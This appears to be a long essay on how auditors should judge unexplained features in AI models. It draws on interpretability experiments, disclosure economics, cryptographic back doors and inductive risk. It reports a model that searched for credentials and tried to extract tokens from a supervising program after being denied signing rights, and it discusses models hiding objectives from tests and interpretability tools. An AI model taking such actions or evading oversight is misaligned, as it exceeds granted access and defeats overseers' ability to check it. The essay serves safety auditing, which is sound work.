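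Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor as a judge to measure the difference between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. An activation's own description scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent alternatives that differed in one false claim, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is compatible with guessing. This is a small test of one NLA, and it assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, which is doubtful because many claims in such descriptions are false.

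All these checks test claims about the text, which the auditor can verify by reading it. She will care more about claims that the model is planning or believes something, and she has no text to check those against.

### How the inventors checked their findings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. They trust themes more than details. They also give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, because they found that such claims were more often true.

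In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the activation. The second line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time.

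The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but a system message showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave more odd numbers, and the effect was larger than when they steered with a random direction.

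Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which adding the direction works much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

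In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, supported this account. An "ends in 91" feature from the earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the answer itself, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

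Automated auditors with an NLA could also identify the root cause of the reward-pleasing model's behaviour without seeing any of its training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, because at a later layer the NLA's descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the idea of reward-model flaws behind them.

### Intervening with matched controls

An auditor can test a feature's label by intervening on the feature, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the label. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from Anthropic's research on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature labelled "Texas" was active before it answered "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the model would probably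 have answered something else.

The auditor needs to know how much of a change is specific to the feature. Suppose a model deletes files without permission in 20 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 after she removes the feature. She then removes several other features, one at a time, that were about equally strong in the same runs, and the model deletes files in 17 of 100 runs on average. Removing the original feature lowered the rate by 15 percentage points, but a disturbance of similar size would probably have lowered it by 3 anyway, so the effect specific to the feature is 12 points.

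The auditor also needs to test the same change on unrelated tasks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used their agent to find a direction associated with explosives in Gemma 2 2B, then steered the model strongly away from it. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request. It still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illicit request, so the intervention had not simply broken the model or switched off all its refusals. They demonstrated this on only a few prompts, so we can't estimate how reliable the effect is.

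Strong steering can push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. An auditor can check for this by looking for the same pattern in runs without steering. Anthropic found that steering an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions increased destructive actions, while steering with directions for frustration and paranoia reduced them. It then looked at ordinary sessions, where the positive-mood directions were more active just before a destructive action than before a comparable harmless step, and the negative-mood directions were less active. This agreement makes it less likely that steering created the effect.

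If an intervention changes nothing, another component may have taken over, or the feature may matter only on texts that the auditor hasn't tried.

### The "transgressive action" experiment

Anthropic's most instructive intervention involved the "unsafe and risky code" feature and Claude Mythos Preview's search for credentials. The user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. When the model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then examined the program supervising it, searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the supervising program's memory. The feature was strongest when the model proposed using low-level tools to read that memory.

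Someone who knew only the label and this session might well conclude that the feature was causing the misconduct. Anthropic tested this by generating many continuations of the session at different steering strengths. A language model judged whether the search continued in each one, and Anthropic also counted refusals.

Both changes made the search less frequent. Strengthening the feature often did so by making the model refuse, whereas with the feature weakened the model apparently never considered the search. The search became less frequent at strengths well below those that made the model incoherent. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. An auditor who tested only one strength could therefore have concluded either that the feature promotes misconduct or that it prevents it.

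Anthropic's explanation is that a weakly active feature mainly makes the risky action more prominent, while at high strength the feature's negative connotation triggers a response like guilt or refusal, which can override the action. As evidence, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its directions for emotions. The ten closest emotions were all negative and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity was only 0.13, and Anthropic did not report tracing the supposed refusal mechanism step by step.

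The experiment shows that the mechanism behind an alarming label can contribute to a refusal. It does not show that removing the feature would have made this session worse, since weakening it also reduced the search. In the Gemma experiment, suppressing a direction related to explosives did weaken a refusal. A developer who deleted every feature with a worrying label might remove part of what makes a model stop. An auditor who rejected a model for having such a feature might be penalising it for representing danger, which a model probably has to do to avoid danger.

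The feature was active at its natural strength throughout the credential search, yet the model kept searching, so the feature's activity is not reassuring either. Anthropic suspects that the drive to complete the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. Other features were active after each failed attempt, including ones for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method.

### Tracing a feature to its training

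An auditor can compare versions of the model from different stages of training to find where a feature or its effect came from. Anthropic took sessions that contained misconduct, cut them off just before the bad action, and had two versions of Claude Mythos Preview continue them: the finished model and the one from before post-training. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the finished model, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. This suggests that post-training strengthened some kinds of misconduct but did not create all of them. The comparison is imperfect because the sessions given to the earlier model might already have been leading to misconduct.

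Once the auditor has identified a training stage, she can search its data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker before the text gave any clear reason to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples.

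Finding such data makes an explanation much more credible but does not prove it. To show that the data caused the behaviour, the developer would have to retrain the model without them and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is rarely practical for a large model.

Where the auditor looks also matters. In the audit of the reward-pleasing model, automated auditors who could search only the early training data did better than those who could search all of it. The documents that explained the model's behaviour were in the early data, but the auditors with full access mostly searched the later data, apparently because they expected misconduct to come from there.

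### When is a feature explained well enough?

No investigation removes every doubt, so the auditor needs a stopping point. A workable standard is that a feature is explained well enough for a decision when every account of it that has survived serious testing supports the same decision. An account here means a claim about when the feature is active and what it does. The testing is serious if it meets four conditions:

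1. The auditor wrote down what each account predicts before she ran the test.
2. She compared it with rivals that are equally specific. Denamganaï recommends this for NLAs, and it matters for labels too, because a vague account such as "something to do with code" will survive almost anything.
3. She weakened and strengthened the feature by several amounts and used matched controls.
4. Her texts resemble those the model will meet in the uses she is deciding about.

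The same feature can meet this standard for one decision and fail it for another. Feature 14325 in Gemma 2 2B seems to regulate how widely the model spreads its probability. Suppose testing leaves open whether it does this on all texts or mainly on texts with rare words. The auditor could approve a tool that suggests film titles under either account, since the worst likely result is a poor suggestion. For a tool that shows doctors a confidence level for each diagnosis, the second account would be a serious concern because medical texts contain many rare words, so the auditor would have to find out which account is correct before approving that use.

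Anthropic's results don't settle whether the "unsafe and risky code" feature, at the strengths it reaches in ordinary use, mostly encourages risky actions or often restrains them. Whether the developer should remove the feature depends on which is true, so it is not explained well enough for that decision. Neither possibility justifies rejecting a model merely because it has the feature, though the first would give the auditor a reason to measure how often the model takes risky actions.

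Under this standard, the auditor needs to know a feature's origin only if the verdict depends on it, for example when a developer promises to fix a fault by removing some training data. If the explanations she hasn't ruled out support different verdicts, she can use "Which one is correct?" as the stated question that a hold requires. Whether that question is worth investigating depends on how much harm the feature could do.

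The standard's main weakness is that an auditor can test only the explanations somebody has thought of. It also depends on the model behaving in use as it does in her tests.

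## What changes if the model or its maker may be hiding something?

Newton could trust the Moon's orbit as evidence for gravity without knowing what caused gravity. The Moon moves the same way whether or not an astronomer is watching, and nobody had arranged its orbit to mislead him. If his law of gravity had exceptions, astronomers who kept looking could expect to find them. Newton's rule that a well-supported proposition stands until new phenomena correct it assumes that nothing hides those phenomena.

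Records from an interested party deserve less trust. At the Welsh nickel refinery, Hill reported 16 deaths from lung cancer where national rates predicted about one. Suppose, for illustration, that the company had known of the danger and removed men from its pension list when they fell ill. The list might then have shown only two lung cancer deaths, and Hill would have had little reason to suspect the refinery, even though his method would have been just as good.

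An auditor's evidence comes from a model that may have a hidden objective and from a company that wants to sell it. The presumption against rejection holds only if neither has arranged the evidence to mislead her, and she can't assume this, because she may have been hired to check it.

### Three possible concealers

A model with a hidden objective might behave well in tests and differently in use. If training has also made its activations look harmless, examining its internals won't necessarily reveal the objective. But a model does not ordinarily write its own training records, so those records are among the best evidence an auditor can get about it.

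A developer can conceal more than a model can, because it chooses which version of the model to submit, which records to hand over and which test results to mention. The auditor's best protection is to run her own tests on the version customers will use. Even then, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, no audit feasible today could rule out significant deception by the developer.

An outsider could also have tampered with training, for instance by planting documents in data that the developer collected from the web. The developer is then a victim with good reason to help, but its sincere assurance that it knows of no fault is weak evidence that the model has none. Comparing the model with others also helps less if their developers collected the same documents.

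The auditor's first step with an unexplained feature depends on whether she suspects the model or its developer of deception. Training records are useful if she suspects the model, but much less so if she suspects the developer, who may have edited them.

### Does danger collect in the unexplained part?

The advice to beware the blank spots in the map comes from a LessWrong essay built around a story about a bacterium. A biologist has a good theory of how the bacterium works, in which RNA does little except carry the instructions for making proteins. She can't explain about 10% of the variation in how much protein each RNA molecule yields, and she attributes it to noise. None of the bacterium's proteins senses heat or works above 40 °C, so she sterilises her equipment at that temperature. But one strand of RNA is folded in a knot that opens above 40 °C, and the cell then makes a protein from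 it that starts a defence against heat. The bacterium survives and kills her. RNA folding had also caused the variation she dismissed as noise.

Applied to an AI model, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. What an auditor calls noise is whatever her method fails to capture. It is not a separate, random ingredient of the model.
2. Training adjusts the whole model, regardless of which parts a feature dictionary can describe.
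3. Training has therefore shaped the unexplained part as well as the explained part.
4. If the model has come to serve a harmful end, its unexplained part probably serves that end too.
5. If the developer also trains the readable part to look harmless, the danger moves into the part that nobody can read.

The essay gives an example of how training could shape noise. Eight features share an activation of only three numbers, and their directions point to the corners of a square antiprism, which is roughly a cube with its top face twisted by an eighth of a turn. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the features to the corners. Sixteen rotations and reflections leave the shape unchanged, so 40,320/16 = 2,520 of these assignments are distinct. Each one puts different features next to each other, where they interfere. An auditor would probably treat the interference as noise, but training could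 favour an assignment in which it is useful.

The evidence on residuals fits this picture, since Engels and colleagues found that the residual is partly predictable and that models use it.

This doesn't show that the residual is dangerous. Training rewards good predictions and high scores, and the auditor is trying to find out whether it has also produced a harmful goal. The essay assumes that it has when it claims that every part of a sufficiently smart model, including the noise, "is optimized to kill you". Even the bacterium is a doubtful example, since natural selection favours bacteria that reproduce, whether or not they kill anyone. Without the assumption of a harmful goal, the argument gives an auditor a reason to search the unexplained part, but it isn't evidence that the part contains anything harmful.

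The claim about training against what people can read is stronger, because it doesn't need such a sweeping assumption. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever a feature labelled "deception" is active. The penalty falls if the model deceives people less, but also if it deceives them just as much without using that feature. An auditor who later finds the feature inactive learns little, because the developer trained the model to keep it inactive. She should therefore ask which tools the developer used in training and base her verdict on others. The essay is stricter and rules out any training on interpretability tools.

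Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind guesses instead that important capabilities, including deception, are in a model's clean, interpretable structure, though he says he can't be sure. He thinks models seem to have some of this structure, along with a huge, messy tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviour.

One reason to agree with him is that a model sustaining a deception would have to keep track of what it was concealing and what it had already told people, across many subjects. A mechanism used so widely should be easier to find than a quirk that matters in one text in a million. The experiments with planted objectives also support this view, since the features that helped the auditors were ones somebody could label. However, planted objectives may be unusually easy to find.

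Nanda nevertheless thinks that interpretability won't reliably detect deception in very advanced models. Its tools miss things, and nobody has an independent record of what a model is computing to check them against. Nanda doesn't know whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to show that it has no mechanism for deception. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. He is more hopeful about using the tools to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

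One proposed way around the percentage problem is to run only the part of the model that people understand. With SAEs, the developer would replace each activation with its reconstruction and discard the residual, along with anything hidden there. This would make the model somewhat worse at its job. A more serious objection is that the reconstruction may carry information that its labels don't describe. In the three-number example, feature B had a strength of 5. If a later layer reacts to the difference between 5 and 5.1, the reconstruction will pass that difference on, and B's label won't show that it matters.

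Nanda would combine several imperfect checks, inside and outside the model, whose failures are unrelated. If two checks each miss 40% of hidden objectives and their failures are independent, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Concealment threatens this independence because the same skill may defeat both checks. They would then fail on the same models and together still miss 40%.

### What concealment does to the odds

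The invented example of 10,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden objective, shows how much this matters. Here, the suspicious sign is a strong unexplained feature that comparable models lack. The table keeps the 1% starting estimate and the 30% false-positive rate but varies how often models with a hidden objective show the sign.

| Effect of concealment | Hidden objectives that show the sign | Probability of a hidden objective if the sign is present | Probability if it is absent |
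|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Pushes the objective into the unexplained part | 98% | 3.2% | 0.03% |
| Makes the objective look ordinary | 20% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

In the last row, 20 models with a hidden objective and 2,970 ordinary ones show the sign, so about 0.7% of the models that show it (20 of 2,990) have a hidden objective. The other 80 models with a hidden objective and 6,930 ordinary ones don't show it, which puts the share among those models at about 1.1% (80 of 7,010). Here, finding the sign makes a hidden objective slightly less likely than it was before the audit, and not finding it provides no reassurance.

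Concealment can hurt the auditor more than it can help her. If it leaves the objective in the unexplained part, she gains almost nothing, because false alarms from ordinary models keep the probability of a hidden objective low however often the sign appears in flawed models. If it makes the objective look ordinary, she loses all the evidence the sign could have provided. When both kinds of concealment occur, the sign becomes useless once about 86% of the models with hidden objectives look ordinary, because it then appears in about 30% of models with hidden objectives (0.86 × 20% + 0.14 × 90%), the same as the false-positive rate.

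An auditor can't treat both the presence and the absence of unexplained features as grounds for more suspicion, even though such a feature might conceal something and a lack of them might mean the model is hiding something well. If finding this sign would raise her estimate, not finding it must lower it, because the two estimates, weighted by how often she expects each result, have to average out to the 1% she started with. In the last row, she expects the sign in 29.9% of models, and 29.9% of 0.67% plus 70.1% of 1.14% is 1%.

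The possibility of concealment can change the auditor's starting estimate far more than finding the sign would. Suppose she learns something about the developer, perhaps that it refused to answer questions, and raises her starting estimate from 1% to 10%. Even in the unfavourable case where only 20% of hidden objectives show the sign, finding it would lower her estimate only to about 7%.

### When is silence bad news?

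In 1981, two economists worked out what a buyer should conclude from a seller's silence. In Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), a monopolist sells closed boxes of apples. Customers can see that each box has room for 100 apples, and they know the seller knows how many are in it. The seller may leave the label blank but may not lie on it.

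Grossman concludes that a customer who sees a blank label on a box of apples can rationally assume that the box is empty. If customers expected a blank box to hold an average number, a seller with 100 apples would rather state the number, so a blank box holds 99 at most. A seller with 99 then has a reason to state the number too, and so on down to one. Similarly, a label promising "at least six apples" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

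Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. Let θ be the product's quality, x the salesman's data and r(x) what he reports. He could always reveal everything, so he will report something vaguer only if it makes the product look at least as good:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x

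Here E[θ | x] is the quality a buyer would expect after seeing all the data, and E[θ | r(x)] is the quality she expects after seeing the report. If she understands the salesman's strategy, both expectations average out to the product's average quality over all possible data. Since one is never smaller than the other, equal averages mean that the two must be equal in every case, so the salesman can't gain by concealing anything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom calls her attitude "extreme skepticism" because she assumes that he withholds only what is unfavourable.

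An auditor seldom has time to read everything, and Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, if a developer offers an auditor explanations of its model's ten best-understood features, she should assume that the other features are understood no better than the least understood of the ten. It would be better for her to choose the ten features herself.

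These results depend on the buyer knowing that the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and Grossman's customers know that the seller has counted the apples. But an AI developer may not know what its model's unexplained features do.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a proportion h of suspicious features are harmful, and the developer can explain any given feature with probability k, whether or not it is harmful. A developer with an innocent explanation gives it, and one with a damaging explanation says nothing. A developer with no explanation also says nothing. Then

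P(harmful | silence) = h / (1 − k(1 − h))

With h at 1%, the result depends heavily on k.

| Chance that the developer can explain the feature | Chance that the feature is harmful, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% |

For a typical unexplained feature in a large model, the developer is near the top of the table. Google probably knows no more about feature 14325 than the researchers who studied it, so its silence would be almost no evidence of harm. But a developer knows what data it bought, which tests it ran and which of those tests it left out of its report. If it won't answer questions about these, it belongs near the bottom of the table, and the auditor should think worse of the model.

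The calculation also assumes that a developer with an innocent explanation always gives it. A company might keep quiet to protect a trade secret, or because the explanation would help criminals. If half of the developers with innocent explanations kept quiet for such reasons, silence from a developer with a 99% chance of knowing the answer would raise the estimate to about 2% instead of 50%. An auditor can weaken both reasons for silence by offering to hear the explanation in confidence.

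The auditor must also be able to check the answer. Grossman restricts his result to claims that a buyer can verify after the sale, such as a diamond's weight, and excludes claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". The claim "That feature is only for formatting" is more like the doctor's until the auditor has tested it.

### Unexplained choices in cryptography

Cryptographers have faced this problem for half a century, because designers sometimes publish every detail of a cipher without explaining their choices.

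IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974 with advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. DES became a US national standard in 1977. The cipher relies on eight tables, called S-boxes, that each turn six bits into four. The government published the tables but did not explain why they contained those values. Coppersmith (1994) recalls in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that many people suspected a hidden weakness, known as a trap door.

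The S-boxes in fact contained a hidden defence. Coppersmith, who had helped to design them, explained that IBM's team already knew of an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which academics had not yet discovered. The attacker has the machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way and tracks how the difference changes at each stage. This is useful because the secret key cancels out. If ⊕ is the operation that mixes a message with the key k,

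(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attack works only if the attacker can predict how differences pass through the S-boxes. For any input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs. The designers required that no more than eight of these produce the same output difference, so the attacker's prediction for each S-box is right at most a quarter of the time. With 20 S-boxes, treated as independent, the chance of predicting all of them correctly is below one in a trillion. The attack therefore needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

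The team kept quiet because explaining the tables would have revealed an attack that works against many other ciphers. Biham and Shamir, who developed the attack independently, write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the secret lasted 18 years. *DES S-box Generator*, by De Meyer and Vaudenay, dates the publication of the design criteria to 1994. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can verify his main point by checking the published tables against the criteria.

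A simple reading of the disclosure argument would have given the wrong answer for DES. The designers could explain the tables and refused, yet the explanation reflected well on the cipher. The argument failed because disclosure would have caused harm unrelated to the cipher's quality. The explanation also covered only what the designers knew. They had not designed the tables to resist linear cryptanalysis, a different attack they were unaware of.

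The **Dual_EC_DRBG** algorithm generates the random-looking numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. It depends on two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* quotes John Kelsey of NIST, the US standards agency, as saying the points came "ultimately" from the algorithm's designers at the NSA.

At each step the algorithm has a secret number s. It computes sQ, releases most of the result as output, and computes sP to obtain the next secret number. Working backwards from sQ to s is infeasible. But suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number d and set P = dQ. Then

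d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

Someone who knew d could try out the few missing digits of an output, multiply by d, and obtain the next secret number and all later outputs. Nobody else could feasibly find d by studying P and Q, and the points would look the same whether or not anyone knew d.

Early in the standard's development, NIST asked how the points had been chosen. According to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, the only record of what happened indicates that the NSA told people not to discuss the question publicly. In 2007, mathematicians in private industry showed that the algorithm could contain a back door. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) notes that the algorithm was also much slower than its alternatives and that its numbers were less random, so there were grounds for suspicion besides the unexplained points. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described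 an NSA effort to undermine encryption standards, and the standards bodies then withdrew their support.

The NSA has not explained itself since. It refused to cooperate when NIST investigated how the points had been chosen, according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*. The agency's research director, Michael Wertheimer, later called its continued support for the algorithm "regrettable", but cryptographers replied in the Notices of the AMS (2015) that he never directly denied the back door. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* quotes Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, who considered it highly likely that the NSA had designed the standard to leak users' keys only to itself.

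Here the NSA's silence was a bad sign, as the disclosure argument implies, because the NSA must have known how it chose the points. An innocent designer could also have easily ended the dispute by generating new points through a public procedure, without revealing any secret attack.

Testing was also much less useful for Dual_EC_DRBG than it had been for DES. Anyone who knew what to look for could find the strength of the DES S-boxes in their tables, whereas the weakness of Dual_EC_DRBG depended on a number that only its designer might hold. Most unexplained features are more like S-boxes, because an auditor can strengthen or remove them and measure the effect. But if an outsider has planted a feature that responds only to a secret phrase, the auditor could test it on the wrong texts for years, and would learn more by finding out where it came from.

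In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices, and in 2014 the United States proposed them to ISO, the international standards organisation. The NSA supplied no account of the design or its security, although ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* describes publishing one as mandatory best practice for a new cipher. By then the delegates knew about Dual_EC_DRBG. The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers" (iTnews, *NSA backs down in encryption row*). Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had succeeded in breaking them.

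Mitchell's position resembles the presumption against rejection, and it nearly prevailed in the first national vote, where fifteen countries approved the proposal and eight opposed it, one vote short of the required two-thirds. In 2017 the NSA dropped the weakest versions and supplied a 22-page explanation, in which it claimed that known attacks left at least 25% of the rounds of scrambling in every version untouched. ISO experts tried to reconstruct this figure and got no more than about 18% for any version of Speck. The NSA's representatives said that the experts had misunderstood, but would not elaborate or say whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not found.

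The proposal passed the next vote by 15 to 7 but failed the one after that by 14 to 8. In April 2018 the working group cancelled the project, saying there was not enough confidence in the ciphers to standardise them. It added that it was not judging their security or quality.

The NSA might well have had nothing to hide. Its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* states that the agency knows of no technique that would let anyone, including itself, exploit the ciphers, and cites more than 70 outside analyses. The analyses are real evidence, since the outside researchers had a strong incentive to find a weakness. The NSA's statement is much weaker evidence, because nobody outside the agency can check what it knows.

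ISO asked the designers for an explanation they could have given, gave them several years, and withheld approval when they refused. It did not treat the missing explanation as proof of a flaw. The refusal was more damaging because the NSA did not have a clean record. Another part of ISO still accepted the same ciphers for a narrower use. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using them in radio-frequency identification tags. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard for Simon in 2024.

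An auditor can't demand a full account of a model's design, as ISO did for Simon and Speck. The NSA's designers chose every step of those ciphers and could have explained them all, but no developer chose the features of its model. She can reasonably withhold approval, though, until the developer tells her, in confidence if necessary, what data it used, which signs it trained the model not to show, and which tests it left out. If the developer refuses, she has a reason to doubt the model that the unexplained feature alone did not give her.

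## What changes if the feature could have serious consequences?

An auditor who has some reason to doubt a model must still decide how much doubt justifies rejecting it. The presumption against rejection holds only if the harm the feature could cause is limited. That is usually a safe assumption for a model that suggests film titles, but perhaps not for one that edits patients' records.

### How much evidence is enough?

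Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that because evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

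An auditor can err by approving a harmful model, which hurts people, or by rejecting a sound one, which denies them its benefits. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that for any given test, a stricter standard produces fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Only a more accurate test reduces both, and it may be expensive. Douglas's examples come from research on whether dioxins cause cancer, where a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

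### Should the auditor only report a probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for every less serious use. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should tell both of them the probability and let them decide.

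An auditor could likewise report a 3% probability that the model will cause serious harm and leave the verdict to the developer or a regulator. This approach is appealing when one model has thousands of uses.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal and replied that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

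Douglas's more practical reply is that scientists make choices that affect the probability long before they report it, and the people who receive the figure never see most of those choices. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that became central to the regulation of dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the rats' livers in 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on every slide, so they voted, and an article about their work called four votes out of seven a consensus. Their count made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its rules.

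A pathologist who misjudges borderline slides can make regulation too weak, by calling them all harmless, or too strict, by calling them all cancerous. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally reduce this problem, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. Douglas claims that when the evidence is unclear, a scientist should consider the consequences of each possible mistake, though she does not conclude that scientists may see whatever they want to see.

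Auditors have borderline cases too. In Anthropic's steering experiment, a language model judged whether the search for credentials had continued, so the measured effect of the feature depended on how that model classified any ambiguous cases. The auditor also chooses which texts to test and when to stop looking, and a figure of 3% depends on all of these choices.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. An auditor is in much the same position, since other people act on what she reports. She can still follow most of Jeffrey's advice by giving a probability for each intended use. She should also report how she classified the doubtful cases and how much the probability would change if she classified them the other way.

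### A rule for withholding a model

Whoever makes the decision needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that the model causes serious harm, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit people forgo if the developer doesn't release it. Releasing the model is worth B − pL on average and withholding it is worth nothing, so the rule is to withhold the model when

pL > B

This applies what Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the action with the greater expected value. His example is a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. He should skate if a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, but the same odds are far too low if falling in would probably kill him.

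In the invented example of 10,000 models, a model with a suspicious feature has roughly a 3% chance of having a hidden objective. If we assume that every hidden objective would cause the harm, we can set p at 3%. When L is 10 times B, the expected loss is 0.3B and the rule favours release. When L is 100 times B, the expected loss is 3B and the rule favours withholding. The verdict changes when L is about 33 times B. The auditor needs to estimate only the ratio of L to B, not the dollar value of either.

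B and L are both easy to get wrong. If customers can keep using last year's model, B is only the new model's improvement over it, and that may be small. The developer and its customers receive most of B, but L may fall on people who never used the product. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to release too many models.

The probability is the least certain of the three, because nobody has measured how often suspicious features appear in sound models. Jeffrey himself noted that many statisticians think no numerical probability can be justified in cases like this. The auditor can still use the rule by calculating the threshold for p from L and B. If L is 100B, the threshold is 1%, and she asks whether p could plausibly be above it. If her plausible range runs from 0.5% to 10%, she doesn't yet know which verdict is right and has a reason to investigate.

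### What is an investigation worth?

Rejecting the model in the second case, where L is 100B, avoids a 3% chance of disaster but gives up a 97% chance of a harmless and useful product. A perfect test would clear the model 97% of the time, and the developer would then release it and people would gain B. The other 3% of the time, the developer would withhold the model, just as it would after a rejection. The test is therefore worth up to 0.97B, and holding the model to run it is better than rejecting the model unless the test costs more than that.

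A perfect test also has some value in the first case. When L is 10B, releasing the model immediately is worth 0.7B on average, and the test adds 0.27B by catching the harmful models.

The main drawback of a hold is often the delay. Suppose a model sells for twelve months before a better one replaces it. A two-month hold loses a sixth of the benefit, which leaves 0.81B. In the first case, this is better than immediate release. A four-month hold would leave only 0.65B, so if the hold would take that long, the auditor should let the release go ahead. In the second case, where the alternative is rejection, even a ten-month hold is better because it leaves 0.16B.

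Real tests miss some harmful models and raise false alarms about some harmless ones. If m is the proportion of harmful models that the test misses and f is the proportion of harmless models that it wrongly flags, releasing the model only after a clean result is worth

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − pm(L − B)

If this is negative, the auditor should withhold the model regardless of the test result, so the test has no value. The table gives the results for L = 100B and p = 3%, before subtracting the cost of the test.

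| Harmful models missed | Harmless models flagged | Chance of harm after a clean result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.97B |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.58B |
| 10% | 30% | 0.4% | 0.38B |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.5% | 0 |

The two tests in the last rows are worthless because a clean result still leaves the chance of harm above 1%, the level at which the rule favours withholding. Removing every false alarm doesn't change this. A test that flags 10% of harmless models is useful only if it misses fewer than about 29% of harmful ones. Misses matter more here because the auditor is relying on a clean result, whereas false alarms matter most when she is interpreting a suspicious sign.

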